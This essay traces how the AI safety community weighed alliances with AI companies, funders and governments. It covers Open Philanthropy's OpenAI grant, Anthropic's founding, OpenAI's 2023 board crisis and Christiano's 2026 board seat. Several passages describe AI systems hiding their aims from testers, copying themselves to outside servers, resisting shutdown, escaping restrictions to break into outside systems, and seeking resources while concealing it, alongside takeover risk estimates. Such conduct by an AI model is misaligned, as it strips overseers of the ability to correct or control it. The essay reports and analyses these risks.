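# How AI safety communities have drawn boundaries around acceptable allies and goals

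## Who the AI safety community is and which alliances it has argued over

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and officials whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. Some work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies that build the most capable general AI models, while others protest outside those companies' offices. The network has never had the money, computing power or votes to prevent a catastrophe by itself, so its members have had to decide whom to work with, whose money to take and whom to oppose. The hardest decisions have concerned allies who could make AI safer but also leave most people with less power.

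The AI safety community is a close-knit network. In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of it, based on observing its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes their findings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, influences policy out of proportion to its size, and is in danger of groupthink. Because members rely so much on reputation, one member's choice of employer or donor reflects on the others.

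### The main groups

The oldest part of the network formed in the mid-1990s on the Extropians mailing list, which brought together people who looked forward to superhuman technology. Among them were the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Michel Justen quotes Yudkowsky from around 1998 calling for the "Singularity", the arrival of superhuman intelligence, as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to make such an intelligence benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did theoretical work on this problem. His blog grew into LessWrong, a forum whose readers took human-level AI seriously years before most academics did.

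This early circle wanted patrons and gifted recruits as allies, and it also helped others find funding. At a party in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who within weeks gave DeepMind its first major investment. By 2023 Yudkowsky was looking for allies among governments, which he wanted to shut down AI development and, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) quoted him, to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if necessary.

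Effective altruism began with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) recount in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The movement's leading thinkers gradually gave more weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. By 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing extinction threat.

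The movement's money has come largely from Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of the foundation's funds come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sharply criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. In 2016 the foundation made advanced AI an official focus, and Justen puts its spending on the subject since then at more than $530 million. Justen's employer, a centre for AI journalism, gets part of its funding from the foundation.

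These funders and their grantees wanted allies who could give them leverage. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, describes their method as a search for a few massive successes, which meant getting people and money to the places where others would make the big decisions about AI. He had earlier coined a term for this pattern, calling a group "structurally power-seeking" if its actions tend to increase its power, whatever its motives. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he judged the community more structurally power-seeking than most advocacy groups, citing its fundraising, its pursuit of influence in governments and corporations, and its recruitment of students. He added that this did not make its members selfish or their strategies wrong.

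Many effective altruists went to work at the AI companies. Most of the safety staff there do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Other staff do capabilities research, which aims to make the systems able to do more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) helped make the safety jobs possible. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the earlier paper turned the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into five technical problems that engineers could study. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, later became Anthropic's chief executive.

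Safety staff need things that only their employer can give them, above all the newest models, computing power and a say in decisions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits them with winning a significant share of computing power for alignment research. It also reports the fear that companies use such work as "safetywashing", a respectable cover for building ever more powerful models at full speed.

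Government institutes came later. The UK's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from leading companies to test models, and other countries set up similar bodies. These institutes depend on the companies for access to their models and compete with them for people who can test them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians entering the field, also lists the British institute as a grantmaker, alongside Coefficient Giving. The states at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports on AI risk. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

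The pause campaigns want supporters and votes. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone who supports a pause in developing human-level AI, for whatever reason. He excludes the AI companies, all of which he regards as part of the same race to the bottom. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns for binding regulation, contacts politicians directly, mostly by cold email. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the group briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 came to support its campaign.

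Critics of present-day harms from AI, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, are mostly outside this network, although they share its distrust of unregulated companies. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) sympathised with these reformers and contrasted them with the "doomsayers" of AI safety and the "warriors" of national security and business. They saw the dispute as a contest over who would control resources and who would be accountable for their use.

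### Empowerment, loss of control and power concentration

Broad human empowerment is the aim that most people, rather than only a few, keep real power over their lives and societies as AI advances. The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, holds a version of this aim. It believes that AI should remain a tool that empowers people and that its power should be distributed. In October 2024 the institute offered up to $4 million for projects to counter AI-driven concentration of power.

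Two outcomes would completely defeat this aim. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct them. Bengio and colleagues use a similar definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", since responders can still act in the first case.

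The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, treated the likelihood, nature and timing of such an outcome as uncertain and saw no immediate risk from systems at the time. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, described behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning and a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

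Power concentration is an outcome in which a small group of humans uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call it extreme only if AI enables one or a few actors to acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

Suppose a company's AI system hides its aims from its testers, copies itself to outside servers and defeats every attempt to switch it off. Nobody, including the company's chief executive, can then control it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, describes a different case, in which an army trains its AI systems to be loyal to the head of state instead of to the law, and the head of state uses them to stage a coup. These systems do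 exactly what the head of state wants. More obedient systems would have prevented the first disaster but would make the second easier, unless somebody had also settled whom the systems should obey and checked them for hidden loyalties.

Most people could also lose power without a coup or an AI takeover. Stead and Hobbs point out that ordinary people have always had some power over their rulers because rulers needed their labour, spending and military service. Automation could weaken all three sources of power. Bengio and colleagues add that the spread of AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital. A commercially successful AI system could contribute to both problems even if it is perfectly safe in the engineer's sense.

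### The contested allies

AI companies and their investors are the most obvious partners for anyone who wants safer systems. The companies own the models, so no safety technique protects anyone until they adopt it, and investors can keep a comparatively cautious company competitive. But these companies and investors are also likely to be the owners of capital who would receive the earnings from AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, by Stead and Hobbs's figures. Critics of these alliances also warn of capture, in which a group that set out to restrain an institution comes to serve that institution's interests.

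National security bodies, meaning defence ministries, intelligence services and the officials around them, have powers that no charity or company has. They can push for limits on selling advanced chips to rival states, a policy that Justen finds both AI safety advocates and traditional security hawks support. They also control the means of coercion. Until now, a head of state who wanted to seize absolute power has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. AI systems loyal to that leader would remove this check. Stead and Hobbs call the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a warning shot for this kind of risk.

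Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that most restraints do harm. They share some common ground with the AI safety community on research and concentrated power, though they look like unlikely allies. Prospect magazine summarises their moral case as the view that AI will save lives and that we owe faster progress to future generations. Many of them also fear an overbearing state and a market closed to all but a few large companies, and they defend the free release of models. Ngo thinks that blocking such releases could plausibly delay interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

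Accelerationists would remove restraints on AI developers, leaving the public with fewer ways to influence what the largest developers do. Some also look forward to intelligence leaving its biological form behind. This position is close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity in controlling the future. Under successionism, broad human empowerment is at best a temporary goal.

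### Talking, taking money, working and endorsing

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement "has grown too close to AI companies". Closeness can mean at least four things, and a person may reasonably accept one of them and reject another.

Talking to another actor commits a group to less than other ways of working together. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries put their names to a list of research priorities by Casper and colleagues. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, officials from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, and Sophie Toura of ControlAI. ControlAI did not give up any of its demands by taking part, and OpenAI did not adopt those demands.

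Taking a donor's money creates dependence, even when the donor asks for nothing in return. The dependence can also be indirect. A research group that relies on grants from Coefficient Giving takes no money from an AI company, but Coefficient Giving's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were major early investors in Anthropic. Funders have also given money to AI developers, as when Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made a grant to OpenAI in 2017.

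People who work for an organization give it their skill and time, and usually gain some inside knowledge. They don't necessarily agree with it. Ngo, for example, was an OpenAI employee in 2024 when he wrote that the AI companies, too, are strongly power-seeking.

Endorsing an actor means vouching for it or its strategy to others, and it is the act people most often infer from the other three. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo cites Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher who joined OpenAI. Christiano's predictions about AI progress turned out well, and in Ngo's telling, colleagues took this as evidence for the company's overall strategy and Christiano never publicly corrected them. This is one participant's reading of a contested history. Ngo also criticizes himself, recalling that he voted down a critical post because he feared alienating OpenAI. If Ngo is right, a researcher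 can end up endorsing an employer by not correcting what others infer.

### Turning points, 2015 to 2026

The sequence up to 2025 largely follows Justen and Transformer.

- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes advanced AI an official focus of its grants.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy makes a grant to OpenAI.
- 2021: Seven senior OpenAI employees leave and found Anthropic.
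- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: An open letter calls for a six-month pause; the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not sign.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley for the first AI Safety Summit.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
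- August 2025: Technology investors launch Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million for pro-AI candidates.
- 2026: Anthropic and the Pentagon clash over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models.
- September 2026: Trump administration officials attack effective altruism by name.

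## The case for working inside AI companies

People who fear a catastrophe from AI and still join an AI company, or accept a seat on its board, usually rest the decision on four claims:

- Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not safety-minded people help.
- The companies that build it decide how carefully they do so.
- Insiders can change those decisions.
- The help that insiders give the company is small compared with the good they do there.

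The claim that somebody will build advanced AI anyway has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, one researcher's refusal changes little, because the company will hire somebody else. In the strong version, nobody could stop the technology even if companies and governments tried together. The case for working inside a company requires only the weak version, so a person can take such a job and still campaign for a pause.

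Few people dispute that AI companies control how much care they take. Unless a law restricts it, a company decides how long to test a model, when to release it and how much computing power its alignment researchers get.

Insiders can try to change a company's choices by inventing a safety method that it adopts, persuading colleagues, voting on a board or threatening to leave. But an easily replaceable engineer has little leverage. Defenders of working inside answer that the replacement would care less about safety, so the benefit is the difference between what the two people would do in the job. This argument is more convincing for a director or a head of research than for a junior programmer, who decides very little.

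The hardest comparison is between the help given to an AI company and the good done, because the two have no common unit. Effective altruists arguing online about a grant to OpenAI tried to estimate both. One supposed that the grant had sped up the race to advanced AI by 0.001% and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. If advanced AI were ten years away, 0.001% would be less than an hour. A sceptic thought that a speed-up of 0.1%, or about four days, might already outweigh the 5%, but was very unsure. Another participant thought that the money hardly mattered compared with the staff, and guessed that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI closer by six months to three years. Nobody had data behind these figures. If the last guess is even roughly right, though, labour helps a company much more than a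 donation does, and the claim that insiders help only a little is hard to defend.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The first large test began in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017), the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation had responded with a bigger proposal. The foundation would pay $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

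The foundation expected general support for OpenAI to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It had looked for organisations outside universities and government that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. The foundation thought that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

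Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The foundation also hoped to make safety work more respectable, improve the career prospects of people who did it and get to know leading researchers. Most of these benefits depended on OpenAI becoming important, so the foundation was betting on the company's success even though that success might be dangerous.

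OpenAI at first emphasised distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce risk, but might increase it if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 it saw OpenAI moving towards the view that such secrecy might be needed, and no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. This matters for broad human empowerment because Open Philanthropy, a funder with a seat on OpenAI's board, was at least open to keeping the most powerful systems in few hands.

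The foundation also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had based its view of which companies mattered largely on its technical advisers' opinions, but it did not say what these two had advised. The ties helped Karnofsky get a hearing at OpenAI, but they also made it harder for outsiders to believe that he had judged the company impartially.

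### How much the money mattered

The $30 million grant was 3% of the roughly $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. Pledges aren't necessarily paid, though, and the grant was larger relative to what OpenAI spent. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which puts its total spending that year at around $32 million. A $10 million instalment would have covered just under a third of that. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had significant other revenue and that it was comfortable with the share it was providing. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's institute one-eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page.

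Defenders of the grant often reply that OpenAI would have existed without it. One of them, who had reread correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started at "effectively 0%", which is surely right, since it had opened in 2015, before the grant. The same defender thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner without the grant and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. The original donors might also have given more. On this account, the grant may have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for a little longer.

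Critics asked instead whether the money made OpenAI faster or more successful. One compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. Thirty draws then give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, thirty more would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it could already afford 1,000, thirty more would add almost nothing. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how the grant's effect depended on the pledges. The grant made little difference if OpenAI could use the full $1 billion pledged, but could have made a substantial one if most of that money arrived slowly or never came.

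### Hoffman's criticism, Karnofsky's defence and the missing review

Some supporters thought Open Philanthropy had got its OpenAI board seat cheaply. Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem. If the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was the foundation's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

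Commenters objected that OpenAI had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and hardly needed a foundation to vouch for it. One said nobody she knew had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman answered that he was worried about people who would arrive a year later, see OpenAI on the foundation's list of AI safety grants, and read it as an endorsement. If the foundation also funded most other safety groups, and none of them criticised OpenAI, he said, newcomers would take the silence for consensus.

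Another commenter said that $30 million might be a large share of OpenAI's cash. Hoffman replied that this would make things worse, because the foundation would then be substantially expanding an organisation that, in his view, increased the risk from AI. He therefore objected whether the sum was small or large. The estimate of a third of annual spending makes the second objection more serious than most people in the 2017 exchange assumed. Neither objection is decisive, however, because real influence over OpenAI might still have justified endorsing it or speeding it up.

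Hoffman's forecast about newcomers has some support, but only from participants' impressions. Years later, one critic said, based on conferences and job boards, that the foundation's relationship with OpenAI had led people to work there. A defender agreed that a general approval of working inside AI companies had accompanied the grant, but doubted that the grant was why most of those people joined.

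Karnofsky defended the grant in 2023 when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that OpenAI had contributed to both the progress and the hype, but not that this made OpenAI bad for the world. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in early decisions. He did not count it among the foundation's worse grants.

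This defence depends on what the seat achieved, and there is little public evidence about that. A supporter of the grant recalled that Karnofsky had made room for discussion of safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but admitted that it is hard to prove what any one director changes. Other supporters pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over the next four years. If OpenAI's computing power grew as fast as the computing used to train leading models, about 4.2-fold a year, that amount would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027. Within a year of the promise, OpenAI disbanded the team that was to use the computing power.

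Open Philanthropy promised to review its grant to OpenAI informally every year and more deeply at the end of the three years. The final review would ask whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks" or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one. The grant was the community's largest experiment in buying influence over an AI company, but people who later searched for a published review found none. The foundation's grants database listed no further grants to OpenAI, which some readers took as an unfavourable verdict. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had by then begun taking money from investors who could give far more than any charity.

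### Why Anthropic's founders started their own company

Some insiders at OpenAI concluded that they needed their own company. Their distrust of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back at least to his first deal with Microsoft. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), from the magazine China Entrepreneur, retells the story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 260 people. Altman began seeking Microsoft's support in 2018. Bill Gates was unimpressed by an AI that played video games and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books, understand scientific concepts and answer questions. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 came closest, so the company's researchers set out to train a larger one that might persuade him.

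After Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, some members of Dario Amodei's team came to believe that Microsoft had obtained more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had described to them. Amodei's team was as well placed as any safety-minded staff in the industry, but an investor's wishes had helped decide what they built, and by their account they had not known the full terms of the deal.

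Amodei and six other senior employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has since described itself as a calculated bet, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, people who care about safety should help build the best models rather than leave the field to people who care less. Anthropic also argues that a small, cautious laboratory would not be enough, for two reasons. Researchers need the most capable models to study dangers that appear only in them, and a company with successful products can influence laws and set safety standards that its rivals feel pressure to match.

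This argument resembles the case for taking a job at OpenAI, but it is harder to defend. An employee can say that the company would have hired somebody else, but the founders of a leading AI company cannot call their contribution small, because they have added another competitor to the race, along with the money and talent it attracts. They have to show that their rivals would have moved almost as fast without them, or that Anthropic's example has made those rivals more careful. They also ask the public to trust a private company with great power because of the intentions of the people who run it.

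Anthropic's founders tried to make this confidence less dependent on themselves by giving an outside trust control of the board. In October 2026, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined the trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the company's planned public offering to put growing pressure on this arrangement. OpenAI's board had similar powers, but when it fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, he was reinstated within days.

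### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's founders had designed its nonprofit board to resist this kind of pressure. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and left control with the nonprofit, whose mission was to come before profit. Karnofsky later gave up his board seat because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped launch Anthropic. But the board still had members who took catastrophic risk seriously, including Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy.

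On 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him and was about to announce it, according to China Entrepreneur. In its public statement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples and did not mention safety.

Most of OpenAI's employees then signed an open letter demanding Altman's return and threatening to leave for Microsoft. The first signatory was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had herself told the board about problems with Altman's management. Sutskever signed too. After four days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him soon left.

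Later evidence has made the directors' distrust easier to understand. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in a New Yorker passage reprinted in *OpenAI #16*, describe a tense call in which the board pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. He replied that he could not change his personality, though he has said he does not recall the exchange. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Murati testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit. She said Altman had once told her, falsely, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. The jury rejected Musk's suit that month, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict did not decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

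The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but it could not make the staff stay. It also could not replace Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and was ready to hire anyone who left. A director's vote gives much less control over a company when its employees and main investor can rebuild it elsewhere.

Safety advocates drew different lessons from the outcome. Some saw it as proof that the 2017 grant had achieved very little. Others pointed out that, in the days after the firing, prediction markets had given Altman a real chance of staying out. They argued that the board had come close to succeeding and that critics of the grant were judging a reasonable gamble by its result. A third group blamed tactics, above all the failure to retain the board seats held by safety-minded members.

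The directors made their task harder by explaining so little to the staff, and better tactics might have saved them. But a safeguard is weak if it works only when directors can win over nearly a whole workforce in a few days, against a popular chief executive and a rich investor. Anyone who joins a board to make an AI company safer needs allies among its staff or an outside authority that can back the board.

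### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He had advised Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, and he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop a method of training AI from human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked for the US government's AI testing institute.

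According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. Syzov (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. On paper, this is a more specific power than Karnofsky had. OpenAI also made governance commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before its restructuring in October 2025, so officials outside the company now have some interest in whether the board does its job. One weakness is that the nonprofit's and the company's boards have almost the same members (an overlap examined in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* episode), so the directors who supervise the company on the nonprofit's behalf are largely supervising themselves.

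Because of the appointment, the government's testing institute can no longer use Christiano for the work he knows best. He remained a senior adviser there, but he agreed to stay out of all evaluations of AI models and any institute matter that concerns OpenAI.

Christiano joined OpenAI's board after a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restrictions and broken into outside computer systems without the knowledge of OpenAI's researchers, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

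The first of his two reasons is the speed at which AI could improve. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, each improvement produces more and better automated researchers, which produce further improvements. OpenAI had predicted that it might have such systems within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take several months to several years. He wrote that within six months of reaching that point, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

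The second part is that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for high scores. An agent trained this way may learn to seek resources, undermine human control and hide what it has done if doing so earns more reward. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility. He expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligent systems if companies built them without much better alignment, and he thought most people could then die.

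He hoped that OpenAI would strengthen its safety measures, slow down where necessary, publish evidence about the risks and work towards shared standards with other developers. He did not think one company could reduce the risk to an acceptable level alone. That would take coordination within and between countries, and the companies could help make it possible.

Christiano also tried to prevent the inference Hoffman had warned about in 2017. He wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify. That is a clearer disclaimer than Open Philanthropy gave in 2017, when it described OpenAI's leaders as highly aligned with its own values. It may not be enough, because OpenAI's announcement presents Christiano as an independent voice who strengthens its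 governance, and many more people will see his name on the board than will read his statement.

Since September he has given several public estimates of the danger.

| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September, statement | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | All things considered | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| 10 November, lecture | AI takeover | Fastest possible development | "Something like a coin flip" |
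| 10 November, lecture | Death, enslavement or the end of normal life because of misaligned AI | All things considered | Perhaps 20% within a year |
| 16 November, podcast | AI takeover | All things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year |
| 16 November, podcast | Superintelligence | Developers do not slow down | About one in three within a year |

In Toronto, where he gave the lecture, he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The estimates cover different outcomes, and the 20% is the broadest because it includes collateral damage short of a takeover. Christiano has called his September numbers a statement of subjective belief. But his one-year figures for losing control to AI more than doubled in about ten weeks. He attributed the change partly to the hundreds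 of mathematical results that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described almost the same dangers in 2016 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Speaking as a private citizen on the podcast, Christiano went beyond his September statement. He argued that AI companies should pause work on their algorithms until they can protect them from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, China might steal its methods and race ahead. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought fixing the companies' security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

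Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, thinks that Christiano's position undermines his warnings. Wilkins asks why Christiano is not doing everything he can to stop his company's products if he believes they could wipe out humanity. Christiano said in his statement that he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. His November remarks show that a director can publicly call for a pause in the company's central work, which counts against the fear that insiders must keep quiet, but they do not yet show that the company will listen.

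His proposal also challenges the oldest claim in the case for working inside AI companies, which is that advanced AI will arrive whatever their employees do. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano admitted that few people share his view, but he thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If he is right, people at these two companies cannot rely on that claim. He did not say where any of his colleagues stood.

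## The case for keeping a distance from AI companies

People who advise keeping a distance from AI companies can accept that insiders gain influence, but they argue that insiders rarely use it. An employee or director has influence only while executives are willing to listen, so insiders have good reason not to offend them. Keeping quiet is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks the company's products could kill people, and the easiest way to feel better is to decide that the company is doing roughly the right thing. When a decision comes up that the insider could change, he or she no longer wants to.

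Richard Ngo has described this process in the most detail, drawing partly on his own career. He joined DeepMind in 2018, worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, and wrote about both in August and September 2026.

### From silence to belief

Ngo went to OpenAI partly because he hoped to make a difference to the future of AI. He writes that fear of displeasing executives governed many of his actions there. He often made excuses for behaviour that contradicted OpenAI's stated goal of making advanced AI go well for humanity. In *What just happened?* he adds that closeness to power was a large part of why he joined.

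Ngo's clearest example concerns Sam Altman. In 2022 or 2023, Altman argued to Ngo in person that faster progress in algorithms would help safety by reducing a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that a later breakthrough could suddenly put to work. Ngo recalls flinching away from the possibility that Altman did not mean it. He changed his mind only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add the computing power that Altman had called a danger. The episode shows an insider failing to ask the obvious question of whether his chief executive meant what he said, though it doesn't prove that Altman was insincere, since executives change their plans.

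Arguments for working inside a company are easy to distort in this way because they depend on comparisons with events that never happened. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without a particular researcher, so the researcher can usually imagine a scenario in which his or her presence helped. Ngo compares this reasoning to that of an investor who admits the market is in a bubble but expects to sell before it falls. Ngo does not trust himself, or almost anyone else in the field, to judge such cases well.

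Colleagues might have corrected these errors, but Ngo thinks an extreme fear of criticising powerful people in public and a strong norm of treating disagreements as honest mistakes stopped them. He had defended that norm about four years earlier, when a member of an effective altruist forum asked why the movement was friendly to people doing capabilities research but would probably shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry. The member felt that even starting the conversation would break the norm. Ngo answered that such jobs taught valuable skills and that charity was better than ostracism. Another member warned that the safety community was much smaller than the rest of the industry and could not risk driving people away. In 2026 Ngo wrote that the first member had been significantly closer to the truth than he had.

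The norm against freely questioning motives does have a purpose. Without it, critics can dismiss any reason an insider gives for staying as a rationalisation, and the insider has no way to answer. Ngo also makes a proposal that is easier to test, which is that people should publicly state the beliefs their decisions depend on and admit when events prove those beliefs wrong. He argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, its employees could have responded when the company started advancing them.

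The most damaging part of Ngo's account concerns the days after OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023. He says that several senior safety researchers feared losing their influence and pushed hard to bring Altman back. If he is right, people who had joined OpenAI to make it safer used their influence to restore a chief executive its board did not trust. He does not name them, and some may have believed that a mass move of staff to Microsoft would be worse for safety.

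Ngo says many people also kept OpenAI's misbehaviour secret because they feared its non-disparagement agreements, which restricted what former staff could say about the company. Paul Christiano signed OpenAI's standard agreement when he left in 2021 and did not discuss it publicly until forum readers asked him about it in September 2026.

### Ngo's objection to Christiano's appointment

Those readers were questioning Christiano because he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, hoping to reduce the risk from inside. Ngo wrote that he was "sad and disappointed". He had looked for any criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's first period there, when Christiano was writing a great deal about AI safety, and found none. In *What just happened?* Ngo says he understands that Christiano opposed the push for larger language models internally. Outsiders never heard that objection, so they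 could not take it into account.

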